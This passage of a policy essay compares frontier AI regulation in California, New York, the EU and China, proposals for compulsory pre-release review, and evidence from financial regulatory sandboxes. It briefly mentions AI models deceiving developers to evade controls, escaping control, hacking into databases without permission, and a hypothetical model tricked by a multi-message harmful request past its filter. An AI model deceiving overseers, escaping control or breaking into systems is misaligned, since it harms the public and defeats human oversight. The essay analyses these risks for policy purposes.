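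This comparison includes administrative costs but not the cost of errors, which could be far larger. In the four-year case, the rule saves $4 million. If relying on the rule instead of review raised the chance of a $1 billion accident by half a percentage point over those four years, the expected loss would be $5 million, more than the rule saves. The same calculation would favor the rule if reviewers missed more than it did. For models that could do damage on this scale, the choice should depend mostly on which approach makes fewer serious mistakes, and only slightly on Kaplow's administrative costs.

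### What California requires

The best-known American law of this kind is California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The veto led to an expert working group, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

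California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The law does not cover capable models that needed less computation.

Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish a justification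 within 30 days of any material change.

The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which the law defines with unusual precision as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

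But defining precisely which risks count does not limit how much risk a developer may take. The developer itself sets the danger thresholds and decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It may publish the report at the same time as the model, so officials may not see it before release. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

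Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as a choice of disclosure over control. The Legislature hoped disclosure would give it the information to write better laws later, and it kept the power to make those changes itself. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the definitions, but under the final law the Department of Technology reviews them every year and can only recommend changes to the Legislature. Requiring the Legislature to make each change is good for public debate, but it makes updates slow.

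### California's first year

Singer, Bateman and colleagues examined the law for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, in *Trust but Verify* (November 2026). They call the law a critical first step and want it to generate evidence for later policy. But much of their advice concerns questions one might have expected the law to settle already, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. A rule offers little predictability while its administrators are still working out these answers.

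Singer and colleagues note that some hypothetical dangers became real that same year, when models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. They want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident explains why they might worry. It covers four things:

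- someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights without permission, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If a model broke into a hospital's database and copied the records, the incident would not necessarily meet any of these conditions. Nor would Heron's flaw, if a researcher found it before anyone used it. Someone could steal a frontier model's weights without triggering the first condition, provided nobody was hurt. These gaps are ordinary drawbacks of precision in Diver's sense, since everyone can read the definition but it misses events that its drafters would presumably have wanted to know about.

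Nobody can yet say whether the law has made models safer. It had been in force for only ten months when the Carnegie report came out, and the state's first anonymised summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027. Even so, California is ahead of most governments in having a reporting system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

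### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher bill and ended up close to California's law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the amendment containing those changes became law on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), so no company has had to comply yet.

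The amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. It also adopted California's $500 million revenue test. Developers evidently gained from the negotiations, even though the lawmaking was public. But anyone can compare the two texts and see what changed, which outsiders can't do with a private agreement about testing.

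Much of the final wording, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), comes straight from California. The differences mostly make it easier for the state to keep track of developers:

- A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days.
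- The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. California's law leaves out those words.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it between them.
- The office can write further rules, and may consider requiring companies to publish or report more.

A large developer will also need to file a disclosure statement with the office before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. This resembles a licence, but the statement only has to cover details such as the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the Act gives the office no power to reject a model as unsafe. A company that fails to file can be liable for $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with over $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

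The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the Act gives members of the public no right to sue. Equal treatment before the courts therefore still depends on an official deciding to bring a case.

Federal politics could make both state laws less predictable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the US government's stated goal is a national framework that would override differing state laws.

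### The European Union's rules

Europe's AI Act comes closer to regulating safety itself. It applies special duties to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which normally include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this threshold, or of learning that it will. Even this threshold leaves room for judgement, because a developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

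The developer must then test the model using state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The duty to reduce risk goes further than anything in the Californian law, which requires a company to follow whatever framework it has written. But the Act does not specify how low the risk has to be.

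The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds some detail to the Act's requirements. Developers can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a framework that meets the Code's criteria (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

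Under that chapter, a signatory defines its own levels of risk and explains which it would accept. It sends the AI Office its framework within five working days of completing it, and normally a report on each model by the time of release. It must update both as the model and the evidence change. The company therefore proposes an answer to the hardest question, which is how safe a model must be, and the AI Office can dispute it. On paper, this is much like iterative review, although the Office need not approve a model before release.

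Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Northgate had a turnover of €2 billion, it could be fined up to €60 million.

The Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding information or a recall. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and close the matter. This resembles the approach Ayres and Braithwaite describe, in which regulators try persuasion first and hold serious penalties in reserve. Supporters of fixed rules might object that two companies with the same problem could end up with different obligations.

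| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main document | Published framework | Published framework, plus a filing with the state | Framework and model reports for the AI Office |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
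| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | The developer | The developer | The developer first, and the AI Office can challenge it |

None of the three laws sets a pass mark for safety. One reason is that nobody knows where to set it, because there is little scientific consensus on how to manage these risks. Another is politics. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

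This weakens the case for fixed rules as it applies to current law. A supporter can fairly claim that every large developer faces the same deadlines and must publish the same kinds of document. But equal treatment on safety would require a common standard, and in California two companies can publish very different standards and both comply.

### Box-ticking, and whether outsiders can prevent it

Critics expect rules like these to produce paperwork. Northgate could write 80 careful pages about its approach to each of California's ten subjects and satisfy the statute without changing how its engineers work. Inspectors like Braithwaite's, who concentrated on simple, visible violations, could spend their time checking that all ten headings were there.

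Supporters of fixed rules usually reply that anyone can read a published document. If Northgate promises in its framework to test for attacks on infrastructure and its report on Heron omits the test, a journalist or a rival can point out the omission. When officials and a company discuss a model in private, outsiders do not know what the company promised.

In a study at SaferAI, a research organisation, Stelling and colleagues showed that this kind of checking is possible. They scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can say exactly where they went wrong.

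Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible criteria cannot fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many left the most important decisions open, using phrases such as "may consider" instead of saying whether they would pause development. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

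SB 53 addresses that last problem by requiring large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks publicly. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But the law may make the frameworks even vaguer. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, so each specific promise adds legal risk, while saying it "may consider" a pause adds little. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

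Their scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. A company might have an excellent safety team despite a thin document, or might publish a good document and ignore it. The public cannot tell what a company does from its document alone, especially since developers may redact trade secrets and security details. Developers must describe and justify these redactions and keep the full version for five years.

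*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, faults the law's enforcement mainly because California has no systematic way of verifying compliance. The state therefore has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law protects whistleblowers, which helps, but somebody inside the company has to notice the problem and be willing to speak up.

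An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required developers to get annual outside audits of whether they followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Under the final law, companies only have to describe how they use outside assessors. Outsiders can therefore establish that Northgate promised to test Heron for attacks on infrastructure and reported doing so, but they have to rely on the company's own account of how thoroughly it tested.

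## Compulsory review, mixed systems and the case against both

A legislature could require someone other than Northgate to check how thoroughly the company tested Heron. But the checker would need a standard for thorough testing of frontier models, and nobody has established one yet. Schuett and colleagues therefore treat the choice between review and rules as largely a matter of timing. They would start with principles under close supervision and write detailed rules later.

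### Principles first, rules later

Under their plan, regulators and outside assessors would closely watch how each company interpreted the principles, while the government urgently built up the expertise to do this well. Some duties could be rules from the start, and others would become rules as the industry learned which practices work.

Schuett and colleagues ask how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it. They list several differences between rules and principles that help answer the first question. A detailed rule suits a requirement less well if nobody knows what good practice is, the technology keeps changing, or companies can easily game the wording. Their example of gaming is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

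Rules for protecting model weights from theft could be fairly specific, because computer security is an older field than AI safety. RAND, a research institute, has published a scale of five security levels. A developer at level 3 could probably stop cybercrime groups and disloyal employees, and no AI company had reached that level in 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A legislature could require level 3 by a given date. Particular products and encryption settings would be better left to a security agency, which could update them more easily.

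Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder to specify. A legislature could now require developers to run such tests before release, a rule Schuett and colleagues give as an example. But Northgate would have obeyed that rule and still missed the repair story. A principle that tests must be able to find serious dangers would let a regulator ask why Northgate never tested a harmful request spread over several messages. Northgate would still design the tests, and officials would judge whether they were good enough.

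This division of labour depends on regulators being better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for them, which is one of seven assumptions that Schuett and colleagues set out. They also assume that developers can cope with uncertain legal requirements, which is plausible for a company with a large legal department but less so for a start-up. Schuett and colleagues write that anyone who disputes the assumptions might prefer a system with more rules.

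The plan is weakest in its early years. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information at that stage, but this is also when applying the principles takes the most judgement. If a government passes the principles but does not hire people who can apply them, developers will interpret a vague law for themselves, which is little better than self-regulation. Industries also do not always move from principles to rules. American nuclear regulation first relied on detailed requirements and moved towards principles over time.

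### Review that the law requires

Executive Order 14409 lets developers decline to take part. Supporters of compulsory review would take away that choice, but they disagree about when officials should examine a model and what should happen if it does badly.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which oversees the national nuclear laboratories. Anyone developing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, and officials could demand the model's code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day, a thousand times New York's daily penalty for failing to file.

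A developer that took part in the testing programme and got bad results could still release its model, because the bill sets no safety standard that models must meet. The senators treated testing mainly as a way to gather evidence. The Energy Secretary would have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

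Belfield would build up to licences in stages. At first, developers would notify the government of each planned training run. Later they would submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, before the run began. Eventually they might need a regulator's approval for the run, as is already required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. Auditors would watch large data centres for undeclared training. At a "release gate", independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could authorise it or demand more tests, safeguards or training. A company that refused to comply might lose the right to accumulate advanced chips, which would stop it from training its next model.

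Belfield expected the burden to be small. Frontier training costs so much that regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies, each training such a model once or twice a year. A modest agency could handle the resulting 5 to 20 annual reviews. But the estimate assumes that progress will keep requiring more computation, and Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements would weaken the case. A company could then build an equally dangerous model without reaching the compute threshold.

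The most prominent recent proposal comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a company that the proposal would regulate. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dated 30 November 2026, outlines federal legislation that would require a company to assess the risks each time it begins training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or government-licensed outside organisations would test the model for dangers involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. Embedded evaluators would check that the company's safety controls work as it describes. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside banks.

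The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei wants officials to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so they cannot make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic has reason to care because the administration had made it suspend access to a model earlier in the year.

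The outline also includes a waiting period that is separate from review. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of future ones. This is meant to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. The wait would not by itself delay a release to customers. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

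Lifland (2026) estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. Lifland stresses that both figures are medians of very wide distributions.

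### A court or an agency

Amodei's outline would give the government much more power than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress until Politico published it in October. Under the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could block a model only by proving to a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and met thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage that mirror those in California's law. No other agency could suspend a model.

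Suppose testers had found Heron's repair story and Northgate had refused to fix it. Northgate's engineers already disputed that the code could damage a real plant, so the government might well have failed to persuade a judge that harm on this scale was imminent. Under the November outline, officials could decide that the risk was unacceptable and block Heron themselves. Requiring a court order would protect Northgate from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it would leave the public exposed until the court ruled.

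The draft would also have let outside evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they examined, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Amodei's outline, six weeks later, partly addresses this complaint by having the government license the outside testers.

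It does not define "unacceptable". Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. A good procedure can force officials to explain why they blocked Heron, but they would still have to judge for themselves whether a 6% chance of getting past the filter is too high.

Congress may consider such a bill after Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects the administration to veto any AI regulation that passes.

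### Compulsory review in China

China already reviews AI services before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the filing works as permission to launch.

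A 2024 technical standard requires companies to show that their model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of questions it should answer. The standard's list of risks is mostly about content. It begins with violations of "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of people's rights.

Hundreds of services have completed the process, so a government can evidently run compulsory review on a large scale without shutting down its AI industry. But this is weak evidence that officials could find a flaw like Heron's. A censor can see at once that an answer mentions a forbidden subject, while Northgate's testers needed a specialist to tell them whether the attack code would work. The rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, although a dangerous one could still escape or be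 stolen.

| | Who reviews? | What triggers review? | How long does it last? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Training above 10^26 operations | No fixed period for each model; the programme runs for seven years | The law bars release only by developers that do not take part |
| Amodei's outline | Government agencies or licensed outsiders, plus embedded evaluators | Training or internal use of a new frontier model | Evaluators stay inside the company; separate wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can improve others | The government, through a set procedure |
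| Belfield's staged system | Independent assessors and a regulator | Training above a compute threshold that rises over time | From before training until release | The regulator |
| China | Cyberspace Administration | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Until the regulator accepts the filing | Cyberspace Administration |

### Companies that hire their own checkers

The Trump administration prefers a lighter arrangement. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new name for AI. It runs to one page plus signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants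 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies agreed to establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into other systems.
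2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

There is a good case for this arrangement. Companies could start without waiting for Congress, and the controls apply during training, before a law about release would apply. People who know the model well do much of the checking. Directors who receive the auditors' reports will find it hard to claim later that they weren't told about a problem. The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. Legislators could then copy practices that companies had already tried,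 much as Schuett and colleagues recommend.

But suppose Northgate had signed, and its outside auditor discovered the repair story a week before Heron's launch. The auditor would tell the board committee, which should insist on a fix. If the directors judged the flaw minor and allowed the launch, they would break no law, and the accord gives no official the power to overrule them. Trump described the accord as morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord belongs at the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid for a whole industry, with only a vague reference to future laws above it.

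The signatories disagree with the White House about what they signed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Amodei's main objection to relying on self-regulation is that a single company that behaves badly would put the public at risk even if most others behaved perfectly. Auditors cannot address that risk if the company never hires one.

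### The case against both

Some critics want neither compulsory review nor detailed safety rules. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The argument is that a leading company helps write requirements that suit its own methods and budget. The company already employs the security staff, testers and lawyers the law demands, while a smaller rival has to find the money for them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is not against regulation but shares the suspicion. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and even if the concern is genuine, Karpf does not want Amodei to have so much power over the industry.

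Anthropic's October draft justifies some of this suspicion, but the danger is different from the one that worries Sacks. Safety advocates objected that the draft would make dangerous models harder to block, which would benefit every large developer rather than keep rivals out. That is a reason for legislators to be careful about adopting a company's text, but a weaker reason to have no law, since companies that oppose regulation also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

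The argument about China is harder to answer. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei himself accepts American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The two-month delay Lifland estimates would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead if Chinese developers kept the same pace. Each additional requirement might reduce the lead further.

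Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. The United States would tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, block remote access to data centres, protect model weights and crack down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

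Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead over China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Fear of China leads some people to oppose regulation and others to seek an international agreement, depending on how dangerous they think AI is.

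Opponents also worry about small developers. A $500,000 review, as in the earlier invented example, would add 0.05% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 10% to the cost of a $5 million one. Review might also in effect forbid the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if the reviewer insisted on permanent safeguards. Northgate fixed Heron by adding a filter on its own servers, but people who run a model on their own computers can remove a filter.

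Belfield's compute threshold would spare most of these developers, even if one of them built a dangerous model. Amodei prefers capability thresholds, which would catch a dangerous model however little it cost to train. A legislature cannot fully protect small developers and also cover every dangerous model. The choice is particularly difficult for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies if a serious flaw is found after release.

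The remaining alternative is to let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm. Courts would judge what happened, so officials would not have to predict it. Developers could choose the most cost-effective precautions and would not have to wait for approval.

A developer can't lose more than it is worth, so it has too little incentive to prevent harms larger than that. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, and its developer is worth $50 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million. A $1 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth buying for society but not for the developer.

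This argument has less force against the largest companies than it used to. Basu reported in September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, so on paper it could cover the $200 billion. The threat of lawsuits does least to deter small developers, which are the companies opponents of review most want to spare. Compensation also cannot undo deaths, even if the company can afford to pay it. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and Mowshowitz quotes his insistence in the essay that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued.

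### Disagreements of fact

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much economic growth people would give up for safety, but much of it depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

The choice between liability and compulsory review depends partly on how the first very serious accident will happen. People who favour liability tend to expect smaller failures first, which would give courts and companies time to learn. If the first warning could instead be a catastrophe, someone has to be able to stop the model beforehand.

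The case for compulsory review also depends on whether testing works. The power to block a release is worth a good deal of delay if a month of expert access usually uncovers flaws like Heron's. If testers usually miss them, government approval may only give people false confidence. From that evidence, Sacks could conclude that the reviews waste time, and Lifland that companies should stop building such models until the tests improve.

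The harm from delay is uncertain too. It depends on how far ahead American companies are, whether export controls slow Chinese developers, and whether officials can examine a model while its developer does other work. A 30-day review that runs alongside a company's final checks might add almost no delay.

Finally, Belfield and Amodei expect frontier models to come from a handful of identifiable companies. If small teams can build equally dangerous models cheaply, an agency would have to find those teams before it could review their models, and a published rule would constrain only the teams that knew about it and chose to obey it.

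## What supervised trials in finance and medical devices have shown

Nobody has measured whether government review makes frontier models safer. But financial regulators have supervised trials of new products since 2016, and medical-device regulators have tried working more closely with companies for about as long. Their record is the nearest thing to evidence on how review works in practice.

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test a new product on real customers, under limits agreed with the regulator. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened the first one. By 2023 there were about 100 worldwide, in fields from driverless cars to legal advice, according to an OECD count in Allen's *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025).

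A sandbox usually offers the firm relief from a rule. A start-up needs a licence before it can offer most financial services, so a quick, temporary licence is worth having. Northgate doesn't need a licence to release Heron in Britain or the United States, so officials who want to test the model have much less to offer in return for access.

### How the British sandbox works

In the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox*, its 2015 proposal, the agency described a "safe space" where firms could try out products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". The scheme takes firms in cohorts, two a year, and each cohort has six months for its tests. A firm goes through five steps:

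1. It applies, and has to show that its product is genuinely new, would benefit consumers, needs a live test and is ready for one.
2. If the FCA accepts the firm, it assigns a case officer to help design the test.
3. The firm and the FCA agree limits, such as a cap on the volume of business, and a plan for closing the test early without hurting customers. The FCA can grant a restricted licence, waive a rule, explain how a rule applies or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action.
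4. The firm offers the product to real customers and reports regularly to the FCA.
5. It writes a final report and leaves. It can then apply for a full licence, change the product or drop it.

The safeguards depend on the product. One firm wanted software to give financial advice without human involvement. During the trial, customers received the software's advice immediately but were told not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked it and a second message confirmed that it was suitable. Another firm promised to sell a customer's house within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital in case the sales fell through. Several firms sent money abroad using digital currencies, and in many of those trials the FCA required a guarantee of a full refund if customers' money went missing.

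A live trial was reasonable in all these cases largely because the worst likely outcome for a customer was a financial loss, which the firm could prevent or set money aside to cover.

The FCA received 69 applications for the first cohort and accepted 24, according to FinTech Weekly's *Is it still playtime in the sandbox?* Over the first two cohorts it accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of those 50 began testing. Some of the other nine could not find the business partners they needed. By April 2019 the FCA had accepted 118 firms in five cohorts.

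### The regulator's own assessment

The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) reviewed the sandbox's first year. Three-quarters of the firms in the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90% of those were continuing towards a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that finished had received investment during or after the test.

About a third of the firms that tested in the first cohort made a major change to their business model before launching more widely. This is the most encouraging figure for supporters of iterative review, because it suggests that firms learned something from the trials while their products were still small in scale. But the FCA did not separate changes that made a product safer from changes that made it easier to sell.

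On consumer protection, the FCA reported that all tests had followed its standard safeguards, that case officers had added others where necessary, and that one firm had successfully used its plan for closing early when too few customers wanted its product. This is evidence that the FCA and the firms followed the procedure. The report doesn't say how many customers lost money or complained, or compare the tests with similar products outside the sandbox.

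### Did the sandbox help firms raise money?

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, made the first careful attempt to estimate the scheme's effect on firms. They could not simply compare sandbox firms with others, because the FCA chooses firms that look promising, and promising firms attract investors anyway. Instead they used the fact that firms entered at different times. A firm that entered in 2016 can be compared with one that would enter in 2018 but had not yet done so. In simplified form, their equation is:

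capital raised by firm *f* in quarter *t* = β × *entered* + θ(*f*) + τ(*t*) + error

Here *entered* is 0 before the firm joins the sandbox and 1 from then on. The term θ(*f*) accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as a talented founder, and τ(*t*) accounts for anything that affects all firms in a given quarter, such as a boom in investment. β is the change following entry that remains after accounting for both.

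The main sample covered 56 sandbox firms from 2014 to mid-2019. After entering the sandbox, they raised about 15% more, or $700,000 at the average deal size. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. Cornelli and colleagues got nearly the same results when they matched 54 of the firms with 158 similar firms that never entered. In the published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), they also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

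The 15% figure calls for some caution because it depends on the units used for the amounts raised. Firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logarithms. If a firm goes from raising nothing to raising $1 million, the change is ln(1 + 1) = 0.69 when the amounts are in millions of dollars, but ln(1 + 1,000,000) = 13.8 when they are in dollars. Their findings held up under other methods that handle zeros better, but the change in the chance of raising money is easier to interpret than the 15% figure.

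A firm might also apply just before it looks for investors. Cornelli and colleagues found no sign that firms were raising more money than later entrants in the quarters before they joined, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, got a different answer. They paired each sandbox company with one of the same age and industry, and separated "screening", in which the FCA admits companies that were already better, from "momentum", in which companies improve after they enter. They found some evidence of screening and none of momentum.

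| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Funding sample | 56 sandbox firms, then 54 matched with 158 others | 38 sandbox companies matched with 38 others |
| Sandbox companies compared with others, whatever the date | Not the main question | 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a quarter |
| Change in the chance of raising money after entry | Up 3.1 percentage points | Down 1.4 percentage points, not statistically significant |
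| Interpretation | The sandbox helps firms raise money | The FCA mostly picks firms that were already doing well |

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Hellmann and colleagues did not find the benefit that Cornelli and colleagues did, but their sample of only 38 sandbox companies was too small to rule it out. Their 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6, which includes the 3.1 points in Cornelli and colleagues' study.

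Evaluating AI testing involves the same selection problem. If models that CAISI has tested cause fewer incidents than models it has not, the testing may have helped, or careful companies may be more likely to volunteer for it. The staggered method would not help much, because it needs dozens of firms joining at different times, and CAISI has agreements with five.

### Effects on the rest of the industry

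Hellmann and colleagues also asked whether one company's trial affects others. They counted new high-growth start-ups in 23 industries, excluding the sandbox companies. When one more company entered the sandbox, its industry had roughly 9% more new start-ups two quarters later and about 4% more companies raising money after four quarters.

Most of the quarters tested for each outcome showed no clear effect. Five independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck (1 − 0.95⁵). The result for new start-ups is strong enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, but the result for fundraising is doubtful.

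If the effect is real, a likely reason is imitation. Hellmann and colleagues cite a crowdfunding platform that agreed with the FCA to let investors certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone starting a similar platform could then expect the FCA to accept the same method, so a decision about one firm worked a little like a published rule.

A private agreement between Northgate and its testers would not spread in this way, because rivals could not see what to copy. Officials could make each review useful to more companies by publishing the kind of safeguard they accepted, though they would have to leave out details that help attackers.

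### Whether customers were safer

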